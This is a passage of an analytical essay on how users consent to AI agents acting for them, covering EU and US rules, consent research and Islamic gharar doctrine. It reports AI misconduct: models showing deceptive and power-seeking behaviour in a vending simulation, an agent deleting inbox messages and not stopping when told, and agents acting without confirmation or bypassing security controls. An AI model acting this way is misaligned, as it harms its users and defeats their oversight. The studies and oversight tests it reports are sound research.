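She can learn more after the employer rejects her. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly harmed by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation may help her challenge the rejection, but it comes too late to help her decide whether to apply.

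### Sixteen more months

The duties in Articles 13 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the amending regulation came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

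Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A customer could object that it demands too little, since a provider can write down the faults it already knows about without waiting for a European standard.

The delay also means that the duties start at different times. The regulation did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. A rejected applicant may therefore be entitled to an explanation from an employer before the employer is entitled to instructions from the AI system's provider. But the regulation did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet and that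 the applicant is not yet entitled to an explanation.

A provider that has sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type without complying with the duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption suits machines that stay the same for years better than AI agents whose providers replace the underlying model every few months. The regulation's explanation of the exemption does not settle whether a new model is a significant change, and providers will have an incentive to argue that it is not.

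One duty that already covers ordinary systems like the importer's falls partly on the importer herself. If her firm were in Rotterdam, she would have to take measures to support her staff's understanding of AI. Until July the Act required firms to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but it now explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any particular level.

### "You are talking to an AI"

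Since August 2026, providers have had to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this includes AI agents, and that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction unless it is obvious that the system is an AI. The duty covers only direct, two-way exchanges with people. If the importer's agent negotiates by email with a supplier's sales clerk, the clerk must know that it is an AI, but the duty does not apply when the agent sends orders straight to the supplier's computer.

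The notice contains no information about reliability, but it may still help people catch mistakes. For example, a clerk who knows that an AI agent is placing the orders has more reason to query a third order for 2,000 mugs in one month.

A breach of this duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million, and a small provider with a turnover of €4 million could owe up to €120,000. The same limits will apply to breaches of Article 26. They will also apply to breaches of Article 13, because Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

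Article 86 is not on the list of duties that carry these fines. Member states may set their own penalties for any breach of the Act, and the EU's AI Office can fine any breach involving the systems it supervises. For systems the Office does not supervise, an employer that refuses to give the explanation Article 86 requires may face a lighter penalty than a company that fails to label a chatbot.

### When a lawyer needs the client's consent

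A lawyer works for the client, so American legal ethics rules require more of her than contract law requires of most sellers. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states follow in some form, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before she enters information about the case into a self-learning tool, one that may reuse what people type into it. She needs it because the tool might later reveal that information to a stranger, or to a colleague who should not have it. She does not need consent to ask a tool for general ideas if she enters nothing about the case.

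A guide by Illinois's lawyer-discipline body, the IARDC, quotes the ABA on what a lawyer must tell a client about using an AI tool. She must give her best judgment about why she is using it, the expected benefits, and the specific risks, including what kinds of information the tool would receive and how others might use that information against the client. A boilerplate clause in the engagement letter authorizing her to use AI is not enough, because it gives the client none of this information. Maimonides rejected general waivers for a similar reason.

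The opinion treats the tool's mistakes differently. The lawyer must tell the client about the tool if the client asks, or if its output will influence a significant decision, such as whether a lawsuit is worth pursuing. She must check the output as carefully as the tool and the task require, and she remains responsible for the work, but she does not have to give the client an error rate. The client can therefore be reasonably safe while knowing very little about the tool, as long as the lawyer checks its output. The importer has no one to do this checking, because her agent is meant to place orders without anyone reviewing them.

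ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, as Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes, and states have taken their own positions. Florida's opinion, from earlier in 2024, also ties consent to the disclosure of confidential information. North Carolina's, adopted that November, lets a lawyer use AI for ordinary tasks such as legal research without telling the client. But it compares giving substantive work to an AI tool with outsourcing it to a nonlawyer, which requires the client's informed consent in advance. North Carolina's rule is the closest of the professional rules here to the importer's situation, because the delegation itself creates the need for consent.

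However, consent may become harder to offer. The IARDC warns that it may become infeasible to switch off some AI features in legal software, and encourages lawyers to concentrate on safeguards when they cannot let clients opt out. This is realistic, but clients have little choice if they can refuse AI only by finding a lawyer without modern software.

### A clerk with a commission

The lawyers' rules reflect a general principle of agency law that an agent may act against the duty of loyalty only with the principal's informed consent. Suppose the importer employs a human purchasing clerk, and a mug supplier offers him a commission on every order. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, he may accept if the importer agrees, but when seeking her consent he must act in good faith, deal fairly with her and disclose every material fact that he knows or should know would reasonably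 affect her judgment. He may leave out facts that she has shown she already knows or does not want to know.

Her consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that could be expected in his ordinary work. She can approve a 2 percent commission from one supplier, but a clause allowing him to "act in his own interest" would not protect him. If he takes the commission without valid consent, he may have to hand it over and pay for any loss he caused.

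This rule protects the importer only from disloyalty, so a clerk who often misreads invoices does not breach it. It binds the clerk because he is an agent in the legal sense. Software is not, and a company that sells subscriptions does not usually owe its customers loyalty. If the provider took commissions from suppliers and designed its AI agent to favor them, the importer would face the same conflict of interest without this protection, and would have to rely on the contract or on the law against deception.

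### A message from the clinic

California has a narrower rule for medicine, Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. State health regulators can act against facilities that break the rule, and the medical boards can act against doctors who break it.

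No notice is necessary if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message before it goes out. As in the lawyers' rules, a human check replaces disclosure. This works if the professional reads carefully, but if she approves drafts too quickly, the patient receives an unchecked message with nothing to suggest it should be questioned.

The notice omits how often such messages are wrong, so it falls well short of the material-risk test for surgery. The instructions for reaching a human may help the patient more than an error rate would, because she can ask about the one message that worries her.

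### What the importer can learn from a system card

AI companies also publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a new model. The one discussed in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* is more than 200 pages long.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had performed best at "high effort", not "max effort". The importer would therefore be wrong to assume that more reasoning always gives better results.

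A model can score well in the simulation without acting honestly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that some earlier Claude models showed deceptive and power-seeking behavior there, and describes Fable 5 as a step back toward those models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) says the company assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning little danger from a model acting against its developers' intentions. The two judgments are compatible if they concern different harms. A model may be very unlikely to cause the severe harm that Anthropic's safety policy covers and still mislead a supplier over a refund, which the importer has more reason to care about.

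The summaries also tend to compare models. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination, the tendency to make things up. An importer who has never used Sonnet 4.6 cannot tell from this how often the new model invents a product code.

A more basic limitation is that a system card describes a model, while the importer bought a product built on one. Her provider added instructions, storage for past orders and a connection to her bank, and any of these could cause or prevent a duplicate order. A card written for the model's release cannot include that product's failure rate, or the version and effort setting her provider is using this month.

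Her provider may know more, because the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on them. But since her agent is not high-risk, the Act does not require the provider to pass the relevant parts on to her.

The law also doesn't require system cards to cover her concerns. A California statute in effect since January 2026 requires developers to publish a report with each new model trained using more than 10^26 operations, and a system card can serve as the report. The largest developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined by harms such as $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, but the statute doesn't require them to disclose the rate of duplicate mug orders.

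### Notice of AI and notice of uncertainty

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they learn | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Firm using a high-risk system | Expected accuracy, known dangers, how to oversee it | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | Workers and people the decisions concern | That AI is in use | Same |
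| AI Act, Article 86 | Person harmed by a decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Mostly left to member states |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Person dealing directly with an AI system | That it is an AI | Same as Article 13 |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Client | Why the lawyer uses the tool, its risks to confidentiality, its benefits | Professional discipline, if the state takes the same view |
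| Restatement of Agency, section 8.06 | Principal | Every material fact about the conflict | Consent fails, and the agent may owe his gains and damages |
| California Assembly Bill 3030 | Patient | That AI wrote the message, and how to reach a human | Action by health regulators or medical boards |

Of these rules, only Article 13 of the AI Act requires a forecast of how well the system will work, and only the Act's related requirements limit how unreliable it may be. The ABA's opinion and the Restatement demand real consent, but mainly to the risks of leaked secrets and divided loyalty. Article 50 and the California rule on patient messages mostly require disclosing that AI is involved.

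That fact is useful to a patient or a sales clerk who might not have guessed it, but the importer knew it when she subscribed. A bare notice could even hurt her in an American court by making her ignorance look conscious. She would do better to borrow from Article 13 and ask the provider to put in the contract its expected accuracy on purchase orders, the number of trials behind that figure, the conditions that lower accuracy, and a promise to tell her when the model changes. A refusal would give her some evidence of how much the provider trusts its own figures.

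## Whether users understand what they are told, and whether asking them midway helps

Even if the provider puts its agent's expected accuracy in the contract, the importer still has to work out what the figure means for her. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from medicine, where researchers can quiz patients who have agreed to join a clinical trial.

Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of trial participants and found that understanding had not improved in thirty years. About 76 percent of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 67 percent understood the risks and side effects, but only 55 percent could name at least one risk. Only 52 percent understood randomization, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment.

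Patients also overestimate what they know. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies, including one of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina. Of these, 51 percent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 percent scored high on a test. More than four in five said they had read the whole consent form. The importer's feeling that she understands her contract is therefore weak evidence that she does.

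In another study from the same review, patients could look up the answers in the consent form during the test. When asked about the trial's benefits, about 97 percent of those who found the right passage answered correctly, compared with about 35 percent of those who did not. Some of what looks like poor understanding may therefore be trouble remembering or finding the information.

Customers often don't look at the document. In 2014, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen reported that only one or two in a thousand people shopping for software online opened the license agreement. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research finding that few users pay attention to or understand the permission screens that appear when they install software, and that people tend to accept a consent dialog by habit if it looks like familiar boilerplate.

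### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. For such a law to work, lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must state them clearly, and customers must read, understand and use them. People must also divide their attention among all the disclosures they receive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubted that simpler forms would help much, because the choices themselves are complicated. They also thought that most people want advice more than data.

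Evidence on simpler or different formats is mixed. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarizes a review in which patients who received more information were generally more aware that they could withdraw and that they had alternatives. But beyond an optimal amount, detail about side effects seemed to become a burden. *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* compares a spoken explanation with a written form. Patients who heard the explanation scored 71 out of 100 on side effects, against 33 for those who read the form. The readers scored higher on compensation for harm, 75 against 58. The format seems to have affected which facts patients grasped.

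Checking what people have understood looks more promising. James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed such experiments in 2004 and found that patients' scores improved in all five trials that tested them and corrected their mistakes, though some patients may have just memorized the answers. Longer conversations brought a clear improvement in three of five trials.

The importer could also rely on someone who understands the figures, much as Ibn al-Qayyim relied on growers to judge carrots. An accountant or a trade association could read one provider's test results for a thousand small firms. That adviser needs the provider to publish the results, so the failure of customer leaflets is no reason to let providers keep their tests secret. The adviser should not earn a commission from the provider.

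Her task may be easier than a trial patient's, because "about four orders in 400 go wrong, usually because the agent forgets an earlier order" is easier to understand than randomization, and she already knows what a surplus of mugs would cost her.

### What people do when they delegate

In Mittal and colleagues' study of Reddit posts, 4,367 posts described at least one failure. The most common complaints were that an agent kept running without making progress (15 percent of reported failures) and that it ignored an explicit instruction (13 percent). Complaints about agents taking a consequential step without asking were more than three times as common as complaints about unnecessary questions.

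The researchers also had each of their 73 experienced users rate five kinds of failure. The kinds users considered most severe tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice, such as an agent bypassing a security control. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, perhaps because experience had taught them how to cope. But the sample consisted of frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped using agents because of the damage one had done.

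People can also be unhappy with an agent that has done good work. Pochampally, An and Chen (*Assistant or Actor?*, 2026) had 20 computer-science undergraduates use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each task on scales from 1 to 5. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it. The students rated their trust at 3.10 for that task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. They rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The task with the highest stakes, identifying the right file to submit for a grade, did not cause this reaction, probably because the students could still check the file themselves.

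Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval. The study does not show that people mind unauthorized action more than wrong output, because none of the tasks tested wrong output. The students also rated the email the least successful of the five results, which may explain some of the lost trust.

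The instructions had also told the students to have the email sent, so the agent arguably had permission. But all 20 complained that it had not asked for confirmation, including one who acknowledged having told it to send the message. Likewise, the importer gave general permission in January but may still want to be asked before a large order goes out in June.

What people do may differ from what they say they want. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks in a program for managing a website. One group worked by hand, another could also use an AI assistant, and the researchers told a third to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The students sent the assistant about 0.39 messages per deletion, the same as for tasks that only involved looking something up, although they should have used it least for deletions if they were wary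 of serious mistakes. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in use.

Dizon and colleagues call their result on risk inconclusive, because a count of messages does not measure how carefully someone used the assistant. The students were also working in a program built for the experiment, so deleting the wrong post would have done them little harm.

Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes a system meant to tell people, task by task, how far to rely on an agent, but has not tried it with users. The system sorts requests into 30 types and uses people's past votes between pairs of models to estimate which model is best at each type. When voters have often declared a tie on a type of request, the system takes extra care, for example by asking the user a question or having a second model check the work.

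A similar label could warn the importer that her agent handles repeat orders well but new suppliers poorly. But votes record which answer people preferred, so they may not reliably show whether an order is correct. Two models may also tie because both did well.

### Asking at the moment of action

If people take in little of what they read beforehand, the agent could ask them during the task. Before sending a third order for 2,000 mugs, it would show the order to the importer and wait for her answer. She would have to judge only that order, much like a buyer with the right to inspect goods before accepting them.

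People seem to like being asked partway through a task. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks, checking the work either at the end or at intervals. Tasks with intermediate checks took 13.5 percent less time, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The checks save time because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. In a 30-step task, a mistake at step 3 can waste the next 27 steps if nobody checks until the end, but only 7 if someone checks after step 10.

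Each check also takes time, so Zhou and colleagues calculate the spacing that minimizes the expected total time. The checks can be further apart when agents make fewer mistakes. However, participants in the study could always redo a spoiled task, so a late check only wasted time, whereas the importer may not be able to recover a payment.

Asking the importer to confirm an action can replace knowledge in advance only if the agent stops at the right points, she can judge what it shows her, and she can still prevent or undo the action.

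### Whether the agent stops at the right points

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models ask when they should. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, the user asks the model to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. It is reasonable to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days. Deleting it permanently is riskier, so a careful agent would ask first.

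The test includes 48 such pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who will see the result.

Ordinary scoring can favor a system that misses the differences these pairs test. Three computer-science students labeled the scenarios, and Pochampally then wrote a crude keyword rule. The rule selects "ask for a fact" if it finds a phrase that suggests missing information, "ask for permission" if it finds one of 14 risk words, and "act" otherwise. It agreed with the students' majority label 69.1 percent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the difference in 22 to 34.

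The comparison favors the rule, because Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios. Still, it shows that a high score can come from spotting words, so an importer who hears that her agent "asks when it should" 70 percent of the time should find out whether it reacts when an order grows from 200 mugs to 20,000.

The models reacted strongly to whether the user had requested the action, but hardly at all to whether other people would see the result. The students who used OpenClaw most wanted to be asked for approval for an email that reached another person, so a model may fail to ask where people most want it to. But Pochampally tested each feature with only three families of scenarios, and other situations might give different results.

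When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The cause is unclear, because the models also had to devise the action and the task did not mention permission. But the importer's agent will be doing the work, so testing it only on judging proposals could make it look more cautious than it is.

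Models are much better at deciding whether to ask the user when they have explicit rules. When a plain-language policy determined whether to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested were right 97 to 100 percent of the time, and their only mistakes were unnecessary questions. The importer would do better to write "ask before any order above $2,000" than "ask if you are unsure".

An agent can still break a rule in its instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The importer would be safer if her bank also refused payments above the limit, because that would work even if the agent ignored her rule.

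### Whether the importer can judge the request

Yan also tested how well people use the requests they receive. In the experiment, 113 adults who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

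| Who decided | Requests per person | Overstepping actions approved when asked | Overstepping actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A reviewer, then the person | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The automated reviewer referred all seven overstepping actions, and people still approved nearly half of them. Those who made their own rules blocked the fewest, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. (The difference in blocking between them and the group with the reviewer was not statistically reliable.)

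The 67 percent may be partly due to who was left to ask, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category did not see those requests. That explains little for spending, where 31 of 35 people chose "ask". Of those 31, 61 percent approved the lounge pass, compared with 32 percent of the people who decided on every action. Nobody's own money was at risk, and some approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But people reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so they could not have relied on that feeling to notice a problem.

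Frequent requests can also make approval a habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may be safe, so the figure alone is weak evidence of habit. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

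Anthropic was promoting its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so the importer might be more careful with her bank account than they were. But if she did no better and her agent proposed four bad orders a year, she would stop about one every two years.

Some users turn off approval requests to avoid the burden of answering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect (a few reports involved both). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) observes that commercial agents often offer only repeated approval requests or an automated reviewer that users can barely control.

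A provider might try to reduce the burden by learning from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue. If the importer has approved one supplier twenty times, she has not necessarily agreed that the agent can stop asking about it.

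Approval requests are often poor. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of those in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even a clear description can leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, an order for 2,000 mugs looks normal on its own. The importer would spot the mistake, even with no knowledge of AI, if the request also listed the two earlier orders and the stock in her warehouse.

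A bare request for approval could even leave her worse off. If she approves the third order without hearing about the other two, the provider can say she chose to buy the mugs.

With 400 orders a year, she would receive about eight requests a week, far fewer than a programmer may see in a day. Reading them would still take some of the evening time she hoped to save. A weekly list of proposed orders might work better, because duplicates would appear together. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans their agent proposes but only 3 percent of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

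### Whether she can still stop it

If the agent asks the importer before acting, she has the final say. If it acts without asking, she needs some way to reverse the result. A supplier may accept a cancellation until the mugs leave its warehouse, but a bank may not be able to recover a payment to a fraudster. If the agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to another, nobody can undo the disclosure.

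A delay would help with orders and payments. If the software that connects the agent to suppliers holds every order for a day, the importer can catch a bad one before it goes out, even when the agent didn't ask about it. Deliveries would be slower, which matters little for mugs but could matter a great deal when a production line has stopped for lack of a part.

Before relying on confirmation, the importer must still know which actions the agent takes without asking and how often it skips a question that her rules require. The provider can measure this skipping rate the same way it measures ordinary errors. If the agent asks every time in 300 independent trial orders above her spending limit, a skipping rate above about 1 percent is unlikely.

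## Whether the limit on uncertain exchange can be applied to AI delegation

The importer will not know everything the agent might do with her money, however carefully the provider tests the agent and explains the results. The jurists' ban on excessive gharar limits the uncertainty allowed in an exchange, so it might also limit what she can validly delegate. Islamic scholars who write about AI have mostly asked instead who pays when an AI system causes a loss.

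### Tool or agent

*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, a Yaqeen Institute paper by AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), treats AI systems as tools. A tool has no will or moral responsibility, so liability falls on the person who programmed, deployed or used it, depending on how the harm came about. The paper rejects comparing an unpredictable system to a trained dog that does damage by accident, or to a child who breaks something in a shop. Developers can restrict what a system does, for instance by requiring human approval, so a harmful release usually reflects somebody's choice.

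They judge a use of AI by weighing its benefits against its harms, giving priority to preventing harm. They work through one case, whether AI may issue fatwas (religious legal opinions), and conclude that it may help scholars search texts but may not give rulings of its own. They set no threshold for gharar and leave most other uses to further work by qualified scholars.

In *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues (2026) also call AI a permissible tool, hold people or companies responsible for what it does, and list gharar in automated decisions among their concerns about Islamic banks.

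Other writers ask whether AI can be a *wakil*, the agent in a wakala (agency contract). *Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil* (Harman, Zainal and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent work on this question and finds that AI can do a wakil's work under human supervision, as when the investment service Wahed Invest screens out forbidden businesses for its clients. But AI lacks the legal capacity to enter an agency contract, so the paper's position is close to the view that AI is a tool.

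Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, go further and treat an AI system as a restricted agent whose code and settings limit its authority. They base this on the slave whose master permitted him to trade. The slave's purchases were valid, and the master owed the debts.

They also ask whether a person's consent still counts when the system does something nobody predicted, and they call this uncertainty "gharar algorithmic". Their answer is mainly about who is liable, and it is inconsistent. In one passage, the principal may escape liability if the system behaves unforeseeably and breaks its coded limits. In a later passage, the person operating the system bears every loss, including those from bugs and prediction errors. If the importer's agent ordered the same mugs three times against its settings,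 the importer might owe nothing under the earlier passage and everything under the later one.

The clearest threshold comes from *The Legal Enforceability of Contracts made by Electronic Agents under Islamic Law* (Almajid, 2010). When a person sets the highest and lowest acceptable price and sends a program to buy a ticket, Almajid considers the gharar slight because the exact price, though unknown, will fall within the buyer's limits. When a more advanced program completes a purchase independently, its user normally wouldn't know substantial details such as the price, the description and the delivery time. Almajid considers that gharar excessive and the purchase invalid.

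Almajid wrote that such advanced programs did not exist yet. His threshold combines acting without supervision and setting the terms of a purchase, but an agent can now complete a purchase with nobody watching and still keep to a price, a product and a delivery date that its user fixed beforehand.

He also doubts that software can be a wakil, because Saudi courts require an agent to be a sane adult. But a law professor he interviewed thought the jurists had set this condition only to make sure the agent was competent. Saparwadi and colleagues reason similarly that a system able to carry out its instructions can serve as an agent. If competence replaces adulthood and sanity as the condition, the importer needs some evidence of it. Reliability would then matter much more than it did in classical law, which did not require a principal to know how good his agent was.

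### The argument in three premises

None of these scholars argues in detail from the ban on gharar to a limit on delegation. Such an argument could run as follows:

1. Someone who pays for an AI system to act on her behalf enters an exchange.
2. An exchange is invalid if the uncertainty about its main object is excessive and avoidable, and no need requires it.
3. Some delegations to AI systems involve uncertainty of this kind.

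It would follow that those delegations are invalid.

Most of the rule in the second premise comes from the four-part test that writers credit to al-Darir. The word "avoidable" comes from the conditions for tolerable risk that al-Suwailem reports. The combined rule is a reconstruction, and it is more lenient than al-Darir's test, which has no separate exception for unavoidable uncertainty.

The other two premises are also reconstructions. Jurists classed hire as an exchange but did not have software subscriptions in mind. Almajid comes closest to claiming that some AI delegations are too uncertain, but he was judging the purchases a program makes, whereas the argument concerns the customer's contract with her provider.

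In Islamic law, calling the delegation "invalid" would mean that it is legally void. Outside Islamic law, the argument could show at most that the delegation is not morally valid, so the provider may wrong the importer even though she agreed.

### Free tools and revocable mandates

Al-Qarafi tolerated gharar in gifts because the recipient has paid nothing and so cannot lose anything. That reason does not apply to a free AI agent with access to a bank account, since the importer could still lose thousands of dollars on unwanted mugs.

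However, Afridi argues that al-Qarafi meant only the loss of what someone pays under the contract in question. The importer pays for the mugs under her contracts with suppliers, so on this reading the free agent is still a gift. Al-Qarafi's reason for the rule supports extending the limit to free tools that handle money, but the rule alone does not cover them.

The law of agency covers this case better. Ibn Qudama rejected a mandate over "everything" because of what the agent might do to the principal's property and family, and that risk does not depend on whether the agent charges a fee. A free AI agent with unlimited authority would raise the same worry.

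The importer can also dismiss her agent at any time, whereas the buyer of a runaway slave cannot back out once the search fails. The importer therefore needs to know only how much could go wrong before she notices and stops it.

### A risk she is willing to take

A competent adult may want to gamble. According to Afridi, people made a similar argument in Malik's time, citing the maxim that Muslims are bound by their stipulations. Malik rejected this, saying that the wager between the two owners of a house "is not among the conditions of Muslims". That answer will not persuade anyone who thinks adults should be free to make such wagers.

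The provider usually knows more than the importer, and she has not accepted a danger it concealed from her. This is a reason to require the provider to disclose what it knows, but it gives little reason to stop her from delegating once the provider has done so.

Another reply is that the loss may fall on people who never agreed to the risk. If the agent bankrupts the firm, the warehouse staff lose their jobs, and a supplier may have made 6,000 mugs that the firm cannot pay for. This danger is a better argument for a spending cap or insurance than for canceling the subscription. Business owners also risk other people's jobs when they open a second shop, and nobody thinks that makes the lease void.

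If the importer is well informed and has protected everyone else, a ban protects her only from her own decision. Such paternalism seems hard to justify.

The objection is strongest against making the contract void for both sides. That could even reward the wrong person, since a man who sold his runaway slave at a low price could reclaim the slave if the buyer found him. A milder rule would let only the importer cancel, and only if the provider could easily have reduced the uncertainty but didn't. She would still be free to take the risk, and the provider would have a reason to offer a spending cap. Most of the jurists would not recognize this as their rule, since they did not let the buyer decide whether a sale with excessive gharar stood.

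### Measured failures and fallible clerks

A provider can measure how often its agent fails. Suppose representative tests show that one order in a hundred goes wrong, that the errors are independent, and that each costs a few hundred dollars at most. The importer can then budget for the year's losses, like the buyer of a large herd's milk. Most jurists would probably have called this uncertainty slight gharar.

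Human agents make mistakes too, and nobody thinks hiring a clerk is invalid because his error rate is unknown. The argument must therefore rest on some feature that makes particular delegations worse, not on the general claim that AI systems are unpredictable.

Part of the difference is that custom can fill only some of the gaps in an agreement. In a passage on Maliki rulings about hire, Afridi explains that a porter's contract could leave the load or the route unstated because custom supplied it. Custom could not establish which of two men would die first. In the importer's case, the agent can rely on custom for what an ordinary order of mugs looks like, but the importer cannot use it to predict whether the agent will remember last week's order.

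Another part is liability, which a clerk bears personally and the provider could take on by contract.

AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that developers can constrain what a system does, which gives some support for calling the uncertainty avoidable. This view is too optimistic about the model itself, which may not follow even strict instructions, but a payment limit at the bank would still work. The importer and her provider may struggle to make errors rarer, but they can often reduce the loss from each one. The premise that some AI delegations are too uncertain is therefore most plausible when one failure, or a run of failures, could ruin the principal and a simple limit would have prevented that ruin.

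### Borrowing a religious rule

Almajid points out that the ban on gharar comes from the Prophet, so people may use reason to interpret it but not to repeal it. A Muslim importer therefore has a reason to avoid a gharar contract even when it looks harmless. An importer who does not share that faith lacks this reason, but she can still assess the purposes that jurists found in the ban, such as preventing disputes and stopping one party from gaining at the other's expense. The British Parliament restricted wagers on strangers' lives in 1774 without relying on the Prophet's words.

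A rule justified only by its purposes no longer holds when those purposes don't apply. Suppose two equally informed traders gamble on the sale of a lost camel and agree never to quarrel about it. Most jurists would still call the sale void. But someone who borrowed the rule only to prevent disputes or protect the ignorant would have to allow an exception, and AI providers would soon ask for exceptions of their own.

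AbuTaleb and colleagues explain that Islamic law separates legal liability for harm from responsibility before God, so a person can sin without owing compensation. A provider that hid a serious fault might be in this position if the fault never caused a loss. Under a secular version of the rule, the provider's conduct could still count as wrong, but not by appeal to God's judgment.

The jurists could also rely on institutions that the importer does not have. Afridi argues that banning the sale of guarantees made sense in a society where relatives, guilds and neighbors shared many losses. If a modern state adopted only the ban, the importer would lose her commercial insurance and get nothing in its place. Afridi equally criticizes people who treat present arrangements as fixed and reshape Islamic law to suit them.

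She also complains that committees on Islamic finance often choose the product they want and then look for a justification. Outsiders can be just as selective. An opponent of AI agents can quote Ibn Qudama on the dangers of a general mandate, while a provider can quote the Hanafis, who accepted "buy me whatever you like". The jurists' rulings can suggest useful distinctions, but a secular reader needs independent reasons for adopting them.

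### Three ways to delegate the same work

Suppose the importer's 400 orders average $600 each, so that she spends about $20,000 a month, and her operating account holds $200,000. She pays the provider a fee and knows that she does not know how often its agent fails. She could delegate the work in three ways:

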